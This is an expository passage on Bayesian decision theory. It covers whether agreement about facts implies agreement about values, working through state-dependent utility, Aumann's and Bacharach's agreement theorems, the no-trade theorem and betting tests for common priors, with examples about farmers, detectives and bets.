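Suppose act a yields c if E is true and c′ if E is false, and the only alternative yields the reverse. One person thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c, while the other thinks E is less likely than not and prefers c′. Both choose a, because each thinks it is more likely to yield the outcome they prefer. If they then come to give E the same probability, and it is not exactly 1/2, they agree about which act is more likely to yield c. They still prefer different outcomes, so they must now choose differently.

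Mongin shows that in Savage's framework such cases arise for any two people whose probability functions differ at all and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Their probabilities for an event need not start on opposite sides of 1/2. Suppose (the numbers are not Mongin's) that one person gives a drought a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.2. They can bet that either there is a drought or a fair die shows 1 or 2. The first person gives this a probability of 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53, and the second gives it 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47.

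None of this shows how often real disputes are about values. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler think that much of the divergence in people's opinions comes from differences in belief, since everyone wants peace and prosperity but people have very different views about how to get them. This may well be true of many political arguments. But people who all want peace and prosperity can still differ over how much of one to risk for the other, just as Alice and Bob both want a reservoir if there is a drought but differ over how large a risk of drought would justify building one.

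### Wanting something as a means

Conditioning changes an agent's probabilities but not her utility function. Alice wants the reservoir only to save her farm. As her probability for a drought rises from 0.1 to 0.9, her expected utility for building it rises from −0.8 to 8.8, while her utilities for the outcomes stay at 10 and −2. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume describes wanting a fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent, and no longer wanting it once someone convinces him that it won't. He also becomes indifferent to an action he wanted only for its effect when he discovers that it won't have that effect.

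Evidence can also seem to change utilities when the outcomes are described incompletely. Suppose Alice's 10 is an average. In a drought, the reservoir would be worth 12 to her if the rock beneath it is sound and 2 if the rock leaks, and she gives sound rock a probability of 0.8, so the average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. A survey then shows that the rock leaks. Her figure for a drought falls to 2, and she now favours building only when p is above 1/2. If the outcomes also specify the rock, her utilities are 12 and 2 both before and after the survey, but someone who saw only the first table might think her values had changed.

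This makes it harder to identify a disagreement about ultimate values. Bob might share Alice's utilities, and his figure for a drought might be 2 only because he firmly believes that the rock leaks. In that case, a survey showing sound rock would raise his figure to 12. He and Alice differ in ultimate values only if they assign different utilities to complete outcomes. The independence argument concerns these utilities. In practice nobody describes outcomes completely, so an apparent difference in values may be a difference in belief.

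People's ultimate values do change, for example as they grow up. But the Bayesian model's rule for responding to evidence revises only probabilities, so shared evidence gives an ideal Bayesian reasoner no reason to revise her ultimate values.

### The same desires and opposite utilities

Two people can conflict even if they have the same beliefs and, in one sense, the same desires. Suppose that in a drought the reservoir would hold enough water for only one of two farms, Eve's and Frank's. Each cares only about their own farm, and they agree about the weather, the crops and all other facts.

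| | Eve's farm gets the water | Frank's farm gets the water |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's utility | 10 | 0 |
| Frank's utility | 0 | 10 |

Eve and Frank rank the two outcomes in opposite ways, because a complete outcome specifies whose farm gets the water and each wants it for their own. Each could still say "I want my farm to get the water", and a psychologist might describe their motives in identical terms. Frank's utility for any outcome is Eve's utility for the outcome with their places exchanged. If both wanted Eve's farm to have the water, they would want the same outcome, but then Frank would not be an egoist.

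An argument that all rational agents must be self-interested would therefore show that their utility functions have the same form, each giving weight to a different person's interests, but not that the agents have the same ultimate values. Whether such agents conflict depends on the circumstances. If the reservoir held enough water for both farms, Eve and Frank could both favour building it.

Gilboa and colleagues describe a duel in which the utilities have this symmetry. Each of two gentlemen assigns 1 to killing the other, 0 to not fighting and −5 to being killed. If a man gives himself a probability q of winning, fighting has an expected utility of q − 5(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 5/6. Since either man can back down, they will fight only if each is more than 5/6 sure that he will win. If they agreed about the odds, their chances of winning would add up to 1, so at least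 one of them would back down. If both thought the odds were even, each would have an expected utility of −2 from fighting, and both would back down. Agreement about the facts prevents the duel, but each man would still rather kill the other than be killed.

### Hume on reason and desire

Hume drew a similar line between reason and what he called the passions, which include desires. He wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason can discover how ideas are related or what causes what, but that neither discovery moves anyone who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and he uses the arithmetic only to find out how much to pay.

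He also argued that a passion cannot be contrary to reason, because it does not represent anything. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but being angry is a state like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall. We can call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief that something exists or that some means will work, and even then, strictly, the belief is at fault. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness.

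An ideal Bayesian reasoner is much like the agent Hume described, with probabilities in the role of reason and utilities in the role of the passions. The standards she must meet are somewhat stricter than Hume's, since her preferences must be free of cycles and satisfy Savage's other conditions. But someone who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger could still meet all of them.

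However, the model does not show that Hume was right. Its utilities are independent of its probabilities because it treats any coherent agent as rational, whatever her aims. Mongin assumes expected utility theory throughout, and he says that under this theory only an agent's probabilities and utilities can justify her choice. He allows that on another account of reasons, people who seem to be spuriously unanimous might agree on their reasons as well as their choice.

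A philosopher might think the man with the scratched finger is irrational because he ignores an overwhelming reason to care about everyone else. She is then using a richer account of reason than the model's. She can accept every step of the independence argument and add a requirement, such as a common utility function for all rational agents. Savage's axioms require neither a common utility function nor a common prior, so each is an extra assumption that needs an argument. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior and provides no reason to assume a common utility function.

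## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart by choices

The argument that utilities are free assumes that each person has a definite probability function and a separate utility function. Savage hoped to derive both from a person's choices, but his method works only if an outcome is worth the same in every state where it occurs. Without that assumption, many pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices, so it can be impossible to tell from choices alone whether two people differ in their beliefs or their values.

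A utility function is *state-dependent* if the value of an outcome depends on the state. Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that insurance economists commonly assume that the value of money to someone depends on her health.

### The rescaling proof

Let U(x, s) be the utility of outcome x in state s. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, let K = Σ P(s)k(s), and define

P′(s) = P(s)k(s) / K and U′(x, s) = U(x, s) / k(s).

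Dividing by K makes the new probabilities sum to one. Then for any act f, which leads to outcome f(s) in state s,

EU′(f) = Σ [P(s)k(s) / K] × [U(f(s), s) / k(s)] = EU(f) / K.

K is the same positive number for every act, so the new pair ranks all acts as the old pair did. The rankings still match after the agent learns something, because conditioning only restricts both sums to the states that are still possible.

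Suppose Alice, the farmer who wants a reservoir, thinks the probability of a drought is 0.5. Suppose also that the town could hire water tankers instead of building the reservoir. We choose a factor of 3 for drought and 1 for no drought, so K = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

| | Original description | Rescaled description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of drought | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Utility of reservoir (drought, no drought) | 10, −2 | 10/3, −2 |
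| Utility of tankers (drought, no drought) | 4, 1 | 4/3, 1 |
| Expected utility of reservoir | 4 | 2 |
| Expected utility of tankers | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Expected utility of doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

On either description, Alice likes the reservoir best and doing nothing least. Someone who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she thinks drought and no drought are equally likely, or thinks drought is three times as likely as no drought but cares a third as much about what happens in a drought.

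The factors can turn her probabilities into any others that give positive probability to the same states. To get a probability function Q, we set k(s) = Q(s) / P(s).

### The man whose wife is ill

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* poses the problem with the case of a man whose wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter in 1987 with Savage's reply. In Baccelli's version, the man is a surgeon called Mr. Smith, and his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the operation. But his life would be utterly different without her, and money might not be worth the same to him then.

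Baccelli works through four ways he might react to her death. In each, $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| If she dies, Mr. Smith would | Value of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| become more cautious | √x | 1/2 | It depends on the stakes |
| give up worldly things | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| care about nothing | the same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
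| enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Her chance of living is 2/3 |

The cautious husband can bet on his wife's death or on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the other bet. If the prize is $9, the figures are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the bet on her death. He seems to change his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes, which violates Savage's fourth axiom. The husband who gives up worldly things violates the third axiom, because he would not want the money if his wife died and so prefers a bet that can never pay to one that pays if she dies.

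The other two husbands satisfy every axiom, so the decision theorist cannot tell from their choices that anything is wrong. The one who would care about nothing if she died puts all his money on her survival, because money would be worthless to him otherwise. The one who would enjoy everything half as much if she died is indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Savage's method treats a dollar as worth the same to him in both cases, so it assigns him a probability of 2/3 that she will live. His actual probability is 1/2. The two descriptions are related by rescaling, with factors of 1 if she lives and 1/2 if she dies.

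Baccelli says that this last case is the least known of the four, though he points to discussions of it by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in 1990 and by the economist Edi Karni in 1996. The case limits what Savage's theorem establishes. If someone's choices satisfy the axioms, we can always describe her with utilities that do not depend on the state, and only one probability function fits that description. But the axioms do not show that the description is correct. Baccelli concludes that all we can firmly infer about her beliefs from such choices is that she gives a nonzero probability to any event in which she cares what she receives.

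Savage replied that the example describes the outcomes badly. Mr. Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and these can have different utilities. The violations of the third and fourth axioms then disappear. But Savage's method requires a person to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which now includes an act that nobody could offer Mr. Smith, one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails.

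The same difficulty affects utilities over complete outcomes, and therefore ultimate values. If a complete outcome specifies the state, it can occur only in that state. The rescaled utilities are then another utility function over complete outcomes, and we cannot tell from any choice among possible acts which of the two functions is Alice's.

### What further evidence could show

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, developed a theory for cases where the value of a prize depends on the state. In the method that came out of their work, people rank lotteries with stated probabilities, whose outcomes specify both the state and the prize. Because the probabilities are given, a person's own beliefs do not affect her ranking.

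Suppose we ask Mr. Smith to imagine that his wife's chances are exactly even, and offer him either $50 if she lives or $100 if she dies. The husband who would enjoy everything half as much if she died is indifferent, while a man who values money equally in both cases prefers the $100. If this second man's own probability that she survives is 2/3, both men are indifferent between the two prizes in real bets, so their choices match, but they answer the hypothetical question differently. The first man is indifferent both in real bets and at even chances, so his own probability must be 1/2.

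The answer could depend on which probabilities we ask him to imagine. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) used preferences under a single hypothetical distribution over the states. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) argues that this version does not guarantee a unique result, because the choice of distribution is arbitrary. Karni and Schmeidler's system does guarantee a unique result. Its probabilities can differ from the standard method's even when the person's preferences look state-independent, as they do for the husband who would enjoy everything half as much.

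The extra power comes from comparing lotteries that give different chances of survival. Mr. Smith might have to say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" for certain to "$0 and the operation has failed" for certain. He may well have a preference, but he could never act on it, because success and failure cannot both be certain. In 2015 Baccelli argued that if the person cannot influence the event, every complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way. He later became more optimistic, arguing in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) against the view that the problem can be solved only when the person has such influence.

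Beliefs and values are easier to tell apart when a person can influence the event, because the rescaling proof no longer holds. The proof divides every expected utility by the same K. If some acts make a drought more likely, K differs from act to act, and rescaling can change their ranking. In a survey of state-dependent utility, Drèze and Rustichini report that choices can then identify a person's probabilities fully or in part. But influence can also make bets a poor guide to belief. An archer who stands to win $100 if he misses a target may take the bet and miss on purpose, however good a shot he thinks he is. Also, many of the beliefs we would like to know about concern events that the believer cannot affect.

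### A common prior by convention

Cowen and Hanson observe in a footnote that if we know only people's choices, we can assign any two people a common prior, as long as their own priors give positive probability to the same states. Any prior will predict a person's choices if we adjust her state-dependent utilities to match. One could therefore argue that attributing people's differences to utilities and information, and never to priors, is just a convention of our language.

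Suppose Alice's prior for a drought is 0.1. Her neighbour Grace has the same utilities, 10 and −2, but a prior of 0.4, and neither has any private information. Alice therefore opposes the reservoir and Grace favours it. To change Grace's prior to 0.1, we multiply her probability of drought by 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 and her probability of no drought by 0.9/0.6 = 3/2.

| | Prior for drought | Utility of reservoir (drought, no drought) | Expected utility |
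|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.1 | 10, −2 | −0.8 |
| Grace | 0.4 | 10, −2 | 2.8 |
| Grace, redescribed | 0.1 | 40, −4/3 | 2.8 |

Under this redescription, Grace agrees with Alice about the weather, and Aumann's theorem applies to them. But Grace still wants the reservoir and Alice still does not. Their disagreement about the chance of a drought has become a disagreement about how much the reservoir would be worth in one. Adopting the convention in order to apply the theorem therefore brings people no closer to agreeing on what to do.

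In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson replies that the convention gives no reason to favour common priors. If we may change utilities freely, we can equally well describe any two people as having different priors. He also denies that we may change utilities freely, since calling an event unlikely is different from saying that it matters less what happens if the event occurs.

The example supports his view. Alice can try to change Grace's mind about the chance of a drought by showing her a century of rainfall records, but those records don't help decide how much a ruined farm matters. If we followed the convention, we would treat Grace's 0.4 as a strong feeling about farms and look for the wrong kind of evidence.

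### Whether reports or a theory of belief can help

The obvious way to find out what Mr. Smith believes is to ask him. Some probability theorists start from people's judgements about which of two events is more likely. We could ask him whether his wife's survival is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which half the balls are red, then vary the share of red balls until he says the two are equally likely. No prize is involved, so it doesn't matter how much money would mean to him if she lived or died.

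Economists have usually preferred bets partly because they want to identify the beliefs on which a person is prepared to act. People can misreport their beliefs, deliberately or because they don't know what they believe. Paying for accuracy does not solve this. Suppose an experimenter asks Mr. Smith for the probability that his wife will live and pays him $100 × (1 − d²), where d is the gap between his answer and the result, counted as 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. If he valued each dollar equally in both cases, he would do best to state his true probability. But if he would enjoy everything half as much after her death, and believes the probability is 1/2, he does best to say 2/3. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, proposed an experimental design to deal with this problem. Baccelli treats the design as a partial answer.

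A theory of what beliefs are might settle which probability function is really Mr. Smith's. Defining beliefs as the states that a rational person updates on evidence does not settle it, because both the original and the rescaled probabilities change by conditioning. A theory that ties belief to known chances does better. If all Mr. Smith knows is that half of such operations succeed, then a rational belief about this one is 1/2, and 2/3 can only be a mixture of his belief and his feelings. But such a theory helps least where people have no agreed chances to go by, which is also where differences in priors are hardest to settle.

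Baccelli warns that results which assume a common prior cannot be applied if nobody can identify people's beliefs. This is a serious difficulty for an economist who allows only choices as evidence, but less so for the agents in Aumann's model, because the model specifies their probabilities and nobody has to infer them from bets. The results about conversation already assume honest announcements. The agents also need to mean the same thing by "probability", and Hanson's distinction is enough for that. So people who trust each other can use sincere reports to tell beliefs from values, but an observer who trusts only behaviour cannot.

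Even that observer can detect some differences in values. Rescaling multiplies utilities by positive numbers, so it cannot reverse anyone's preferences within a single state. Suppose Bob, who minds the expense more than Alice does, gives a drought a probability of 0.5. His opposition to the reservoir could equally come from someone with Alice's utilities who gives a drought a probability of 1/16. But Carol, who loves the valley, would oppose the reservoir even if she were certain of a drought, whereas Alice would support it if she were certain of one. As long as the states leave out nothing relevant, no choice of priors can explain that difference.

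## When agreement extends to actions, bets and trades

Aumann's theorem is about probabilities, but a similar theorem holds for actions. The economists Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently proved that if people follow the same rule for turning information into decisions, and their decisions are common knowledge, they make the same decision. This doesn't show that agreement about facts leads to agreement about what to do, because ideal Bayesian reasoners follow the same rule in every decision only if they already have the same values.

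In a story that Aumann attributes to Bacharach, a chief of police puts two detectives on a murder case and orders them not to share information. They trained at the same police school, so the same clues would lead them to the same conclusion. The night before they must decide whom to arrest, they meet and tell each other their plans but not their clues. If they leave with common knowledge of both plans, they must be planning to arrest the same person, although neither knows the other's clues.

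### The theorem for acts

A *decision rule* D assigns an act to each body of information, which we can write as the set of states that the information leaves possible. Agents are *like-minded* if they have the same rule, so that they would choose the same act if they had the same information. The theorem also requires the rule to satisfy the *sure-thing principle*. If E and F are sets with no state in common, then

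if D(E) = a and D(F) = a, then D(E or F) = a.

The principle comes from an example of Savage's, which Samet (2022) quotes in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy without knowing who will win, assuming that his purchase does not affect the election. Savage had no formal model of knowledge, so he did not consider his second axiom a full statement of this idea.

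An agent who maximises expected utility satisfies the principle, because the expected utility of an act given "E or F" is a weighted average of its expected utilities given E and given F. If an act is the best one in both cases, it is also the best one on average. (If several acts tie for best, she must break ties in a fixed order.)

The proof follows Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Agent 1 chooses a₁ and Agent 2 chooses a₂. Let M again be the group containing the actual state in the finest common coarsening. M is made up of Agent 1's groups C₁, …, Cₙ. She chooses a₁ in all of them, so D(C₁) = … = D(Cₙ) = a₁, and by the sure-thing principle D(M) = a₁. The same steps with Agent 2's groups give D(M) = a₂. A rule assigns only one act to M, so a₁ = a₂. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the act is announcing one's posterior for an event. That rule satisfies the sure-thing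 principle because of the averaging in his proof.

The agents need not agree about the probabilities behind their choice. Alice, the farmer, favours building the reservoir whenever the probability of a drought is above 1/6. If a neighbour has the same prior and utilities, the two could have common knowledge that both favour building, even though one puts the probability of a drought at 0.3 and the other at 0.9.

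### Why like-minded agents must share values

Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior and have both seen the same forecast, which gives a drought a probability of 0.5. Alice favours building, Bob opposes it, and they tell each other so. Their choices are now common knowledge, but they still differ. Each follows a rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle, but the two rules are different. In the proof, Alice's rule therefore gives "build" for M and Bob's gives "do not build", so there is no contradiction.

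Two people can share a rule for one decision without sharing values. A fish farmer might want the reservoir for his own business and, like Alice, favour building it whenever the probability of a drought is above 1/6. The theorem then applies to their votes on the reservoir, but they could still disagree about who should get the water.

Two agents share a rule for every possible decision only if they make the same choice from any set of acts whenever they have the same information, and so rank all acts in the same way. If the value of an outcome does not depend on the state, then by Savage's theorem only one probability function fits that ranking, and only one utility function apart from its zero and unit. The agents must therefore have the same prior and the same ultimate values. If the value of an outcome can depend on the state, agents whose probabilities and utilities differ only by rescaling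 could also share the rule. But these agents would still have the same preferences within each state, and Alice and Carol do not.

The two egoists, Eve and Frank, are not like-minded in this sense either, although both follow the rule "vote for your own farm".

The theorem therefore assumes that the agents have the same values. Samet calls it "essential" that they share interests, since otherwise nobody could infer from one agent's decision what another should decide. His example is two doctors who both care only about what is best for their patient. Even the businessman needs this assumption when he reasons about what he would do tomorrow, after the election. If he expected his tastes to change overnight, tomorrow's decision might be a poor guide to today's.

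### Information that nobody could have

In 1990 Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the proof applies the rule to bodies of information that no agent could have. Tarbush divides the objection into two parts in *Agreeing on decisions* (2013). First, the sure-thing principle requires a decision for the union of several of an agent's groups, but she always knows which group she is in. Second, like-mindedness requires a decision from Agent 1 for each of Agent 2's groups, which are usually not among Agent 1's own.

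In a partition model, an agent cannot know strictly less in one state than in another. Suppose she knows some fact in state 1 but not in state 2. Then in state 2 she knows that she does not know it, which she does not know in state 1. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, concludes that we cannot rank an agent's knowledge in two states unless it is the same in both.

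Moses and Nachum's counterexample has three suspects, A, B and C, and two detectives who follow the same rule:

- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you can rule out exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- If you cannot rule out anyone, arrest nobody.

Columbo has ruled out one suspect and Maigret has no clues.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
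|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | A | B | A | C |
| Suspect Columbo has ruled out | C | C | B | B |
| Columbo's decision | arrest A | arrest A | arrest A | arrest A |
| Maigret's decision | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest | no arrest |

Maigret learns nothing from hearing that Columbo will arrest A, because Columbo would do so whether he had ruled out B or C. The two detectives follow the same rule and have common knowledge that they disagree.

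If we look only at suspects, the rule satisfies the sure-thing principle. Any two different lists of remaining suspects that lead to the same decision overlap, as {A, B} and {A, C} do, so the principle does not apply to them. But the states also specify what Columbo has learned, and the sets of states {1, 2} and {3, 4} do not overlap. The rule gives the decision to arrest A for both sets, so Bacharach's version of the principle requires Maigret to arrest A too.

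Moses and Nachum thought it made no sense for Columbo to ask what he would do with Maigret's information. Maigret knows that Columbo has ruled out either B or C, but Maigret can rule out neither. If Columbo had exactly that information, he would know that he had ruled out one of them and yet be unable to rule out either.

The objection does little to weaken the theorem for ideal Bayesian reasoners. We can calculate the expected utility of an act given M even if nobody could have M as their information, and the averaging still works. No single prior and utility function could produce the police rule, because if arresting A is better than arresting nobody given {1, 2} and also given {3, 4}, it is better given all four states. The objection is more serious for rules that do not come from expected utility, which Cave and Bacharach also meant to cover.

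Samet (2010) repaired the theorem by comparing two people in the same state instead of one person in different states. His *interpersonal sure-thing principle* is that if you know someone is at least as well informed as you are, and you know her decision, you should make the same decision. Maigret knows that Columbo is at least as well informed as he is, so he should also arrest A. The police rule violates this principle.

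The principle is not enough by itself, because there may be no one who knows that someone else is at least as well informed as they are. Samet therefore imagines adding a third detective, E. P. Dummy, who gets all his information from television. The others know at least as much as he does, so his arrival gives them no reason to change their decisions. Samet requires that we could assign decisions to any such newcomer without violating the principle.

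We can then give Dummy the finest common coarsening as his partition, so that he knows exactly what is common knowledge among the others. His information is now M, which was nobody's information in the original proof. If the others' decisions are common knowledge, he knows what each of them has decided, and he knows that each is at least as well informed as he is. The principle then requires his decision to match every one of theirs, so theirs must all be the same.

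Tarbush instead adds imaginary states in which an agent is secretly more ignorant. In one of these, Columbo has lost his clue, but everyone else still believes that he has it. He cannot rule out any of the original four states, and in all of them he would have had a clue, so he does not realise how little he knows. The sure-thing principle now requires that if Columbo would make the same decision with either clue, he would also make it if he had secretly lost the clue. The police rule violates this requirement too. Like-minded agents need to decide alike only when both could have the same information, in either an original or an imaginary state. This is enough for the proof, since there are imaginary states in which each agent's information is M.

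In *Agreeing on Decisions*, Aumann and Hart also restate the theorem to avoid the flaw. According to Tarbush, they assume that what people know about each other's knowledge is irrelevant to their decisions.

None of these repairs removes the need for shared values. Bob may know that Alice favours the reservoir and has all his information about the weather and more. Samet's principle implies that he should favour it too, but he has good reason not to if she still gives a drought a probability below 3/4.

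### Why private information alone creates no trade

People who bet or trade take opposite sides and may have different utilities, but common knowledge still limits what they can agree to. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) describes a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and has to decide whether to use it to speculate. The paper's *no-trade theorem* has four premises.

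- The traders start from an *efficient* allocation. Before the private information arrives, no available trade would make anyone better off, by their own lights, without making someone else worse off.
- The traders are averse to risk, or at least do not like it. They never prefer a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain.
- Their beliefs are *concordant*. They may assign different probabilities to a drought, but they agree on how likely each possible report is if there is a drought, and how likely it is if there is not.
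- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it.

Under these conditions, everyone is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they are all strictly risk-averse, they do not trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

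To see why, suppose that a trade is common knowledge in this way and that someone strictly prefers it to no trade. Each trader is willing to make it in each of her groups inside M. Before anyone received a report, the traders could therefore have agreed to make this trade if M happened and otherwise do nothing. Averaging over her groups, each trader would have expected to do at least as well as without the agreement, and one would have expected to do better, so the starting allocation could not have been efficient.

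The argument needs one more step if M depends on the reports but the traders could make contracts only about the drought itself. They can replace the uncertain payments in the agreement with the average payments given a drought and given no drought. Concordant beliefs ensure that they agree on these averages, and traders who dislike risk are no worse off with them. *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade* shows that if contracts can cover every contingency, the traders need not dislike risk or agree about how to read the evidence. Each trader then only needs to value an act by adding up separate values for the different states, as anyone who maximises expected utility does.

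Milgrom and Stokey give an example of a bet that two people accept until they reason far enough about each other. Agent 1 wins a dollar from Agent 2 if an event is true and pays her a dollar if it is false. Both are risk-neutral. Their common prior for the event and five possible signals is as follows.

| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event true | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
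| Event false | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent 1 can tell {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} apart, and Agent 2 can tell {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} apart. The actual signal is 3. Agent 1 thinks the event is true with probability 0.20/0.30 = 2/3, and Agent 2 thinks it is false with probability 2/3, so both want to bet.

Each agent may then ask what to infer from the other's willingness to accept. Agent 1 knows that the signal is 3 or 4. If it is 4, Agent 2 thinks the event is false with probability 0.25/0.45 = 5/9, so on her own evidence she would accept in either case, and Agent 1 seems to learn nothing from her acceptance. Agent 2 reasons in the same way about Agent 1, and both still accept.

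The bet fails when the agents reason further about when the other would accept. Agent 2 would refuse at signal 1, where the event is probably true. So if Agent 1 is in {1, 2} and Agent 2 accepts, the signal must be 2, where Agent 1 has only a 1/4 chance of winning. Agent 1 should therefore refuse in {1, 2}, and he would also refuse at signal 5. By the same reasoning, Agent 2 should refuse in {4, 5}, because Agent 1 would accept there only if the signal was 4. The bet can now take place only at signal 3, where the event has an even chance of being true. Neither agent expects to gain, and both will refuse if they dislike risk even slightly.

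Milgrom and Stokey show that private information can still affect prices even though nobody trades. When a market reopens after the reports arrive, the change in prices can reveal everything relevant in those reports. Suppose a claim that pays a dollar if there is a drought costs a quarter as much as one that pays a dollar if there isn't. If the reports taken together are three times as likely in a drought as without one, the first claim will now cost three quarters as much as the second. This change depends only on the evidence, although the original prices depend partly on what people want.

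The theorem does not apply to people who read the evidence differently. If one farmer thinks a red sky is a sign of drought and another thinks it means nothing, a red sky that both can see may lead them to bet. Milgrom and Stokey show that when all the evidence is public, traders with smooth utility functions and an efficient starting allocation will trade again exactly when they disagree about how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over another.

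### Trade from differences in tastes and attitudes to risk

The no-trade theorem allows people to want different things. It assumes only that they have already made any trades that those differences made worthwhile.

For example, Ina and Jon each have four apples and four pears. An apple is worth 2 to Ina and a pear is worth 1, while for Jon it is the other way round. Each starts with a total utility of 12. If Ina gives Jon all her pears for all his apples, each has 16. Now Jon would want at least two apples for a pear, and Ina would give at most half an apple, so they stop trading even though their tastes are as different as before.

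Differences in attitude to risk can also lead to trade. Suppose a farmer and a grain dealer agree that the chance of a drought is 1/2. The farmer's harvest will be worth $100 without a drought and nothing with one, and she has no other money. Her utility for $x is √x, so her expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as from $25 for certain. The dealer does not mind risk, so the harvest is worth $50 to him. If he buys it for $36, her utility rises to 6 and he expects to gain $14.

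The dealer now bears all the risk, and no further trade would benefit both. Suppose he then sees a private forecast that raises his probability of a drought to 0.8. The harvest is now worth only $20 to him, so he offers to sell it back for $21. If the farmer still gave a drought a probability of 1/2, she would accept, because ending up with $15 or $115 would give her an expected utility of about 7.3, compared with the 6 she already has. But she can work out that he would sell at this price only if he thought a drought was at least 79% likely. At 79%, her expected utility from buying is only about 5.3, so she refuses.

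### A betting test for common priors

With a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that everyone expects to make money from a bet. According to *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Morris, Samet and Yossi Feinberg independently proved the converse. If a model has finitely many states and common knowledge rules out none of them, the agents have a common prior exactly when no bet exists from which, in every state, each of them expects to gain.

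One direction is easy to prove, namely that a common prior rules out a bet that every agent expects to gain from in every state. The payments in a bet add up to zero, so if the agents have a common prior, their expected gains before they learn anything also add up to zero. But if every agent expected to gain in every state after receiving their information, those earlier expected gains would all be positive and could not add up to zero.

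For the other direction, *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) starts from the set of priors that could have produced an agent's posteriors. These priors are all the weighted averages of her posteriors in her different groups. The agents have a common prior if their sets share a point. If two agents' sets share no point, a plane separates them, and its equation gives the payments of a bet. One agent expects to gain from the bet whatever group she is in, and the other expects to gain from taking the opposite side. Samet extended this method to any number of agents.

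Suppose there are four states, numbered 1 to 4. Agent 1 can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4} and thinks the two states in each group are equally likely. Agent 2 can tell {1, 3} from {2, 4}. She thinks states 1 and 3 are equally likely, but state 2 is twice as likely as state 4. A common prior would have to give state 1 the same probability as state 2, state 2 twice that of state 4, state 4 the same as state 3, and state 3 the same as state 1. This would make state 1 twice as likely as itself, so there is no common prior. Both agents like the following bet.

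| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 receives from Agent 2 | $6 | −$5 | −$7 | $8 |

Agent 1 expects to gain 50 cents in either group. Agent 2 expects to gain 50 cents in {1, 3} and about 67 cents in {2, 4}.

Yet if these agents have common knowledge of both their posteriors for an event, the two posteriors must be equal. Agent 2's posterior for any event is 0, 1/2 or 1 in her first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in her second, so it can be the same in both only if it is 0 or 1. The event then contains either no states or all of them, so Agent 1 has the same posterior. Two people can therefore satisfy the conclusion of Aumann's theorem for every event without having a common prior. The bet shows that they lack one because its payments can take several values.

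Bonanno and Nehring use a broader notion of agreement to give the common prior a meaning when there was no earlier stage at which people had the same information. They consider every feature of a belief for which, if two probability functions share the feature, any mixture of them does too. Examples are the probability of an event, the expected payoff of a bet, and the set of acts with the highest expected utility. They proved that two people have a local version of a common prior exactly when they cannot agree to disagree about any such feature. The set of best acts is calculated with the same utility function for both people, so comparing their sets shows what their beliefs would lead them to do if they had the same values.

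The betting test also leaves values out, because it measures gains in money. The farmer and the grain dealer assigned the same probability to a drought, and both were glad when she sold him her harvest. She expected to lose $14 on average, so the test does not count the sale as a bet that favours both.

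## If values were beliefs about moral facts

Carol thinks flooding the valley would be wrong even in a drought, and Alice disagrees. This report has so far treated this as a difference in what they want. If moral questions have objectively correct answers, as moral realists hold, they may instead disagree about a fact. Ideal Bayesian reasoners with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they disagree about a fact, so moral realism looks like the most direct way to extend the agreement theorems to values.

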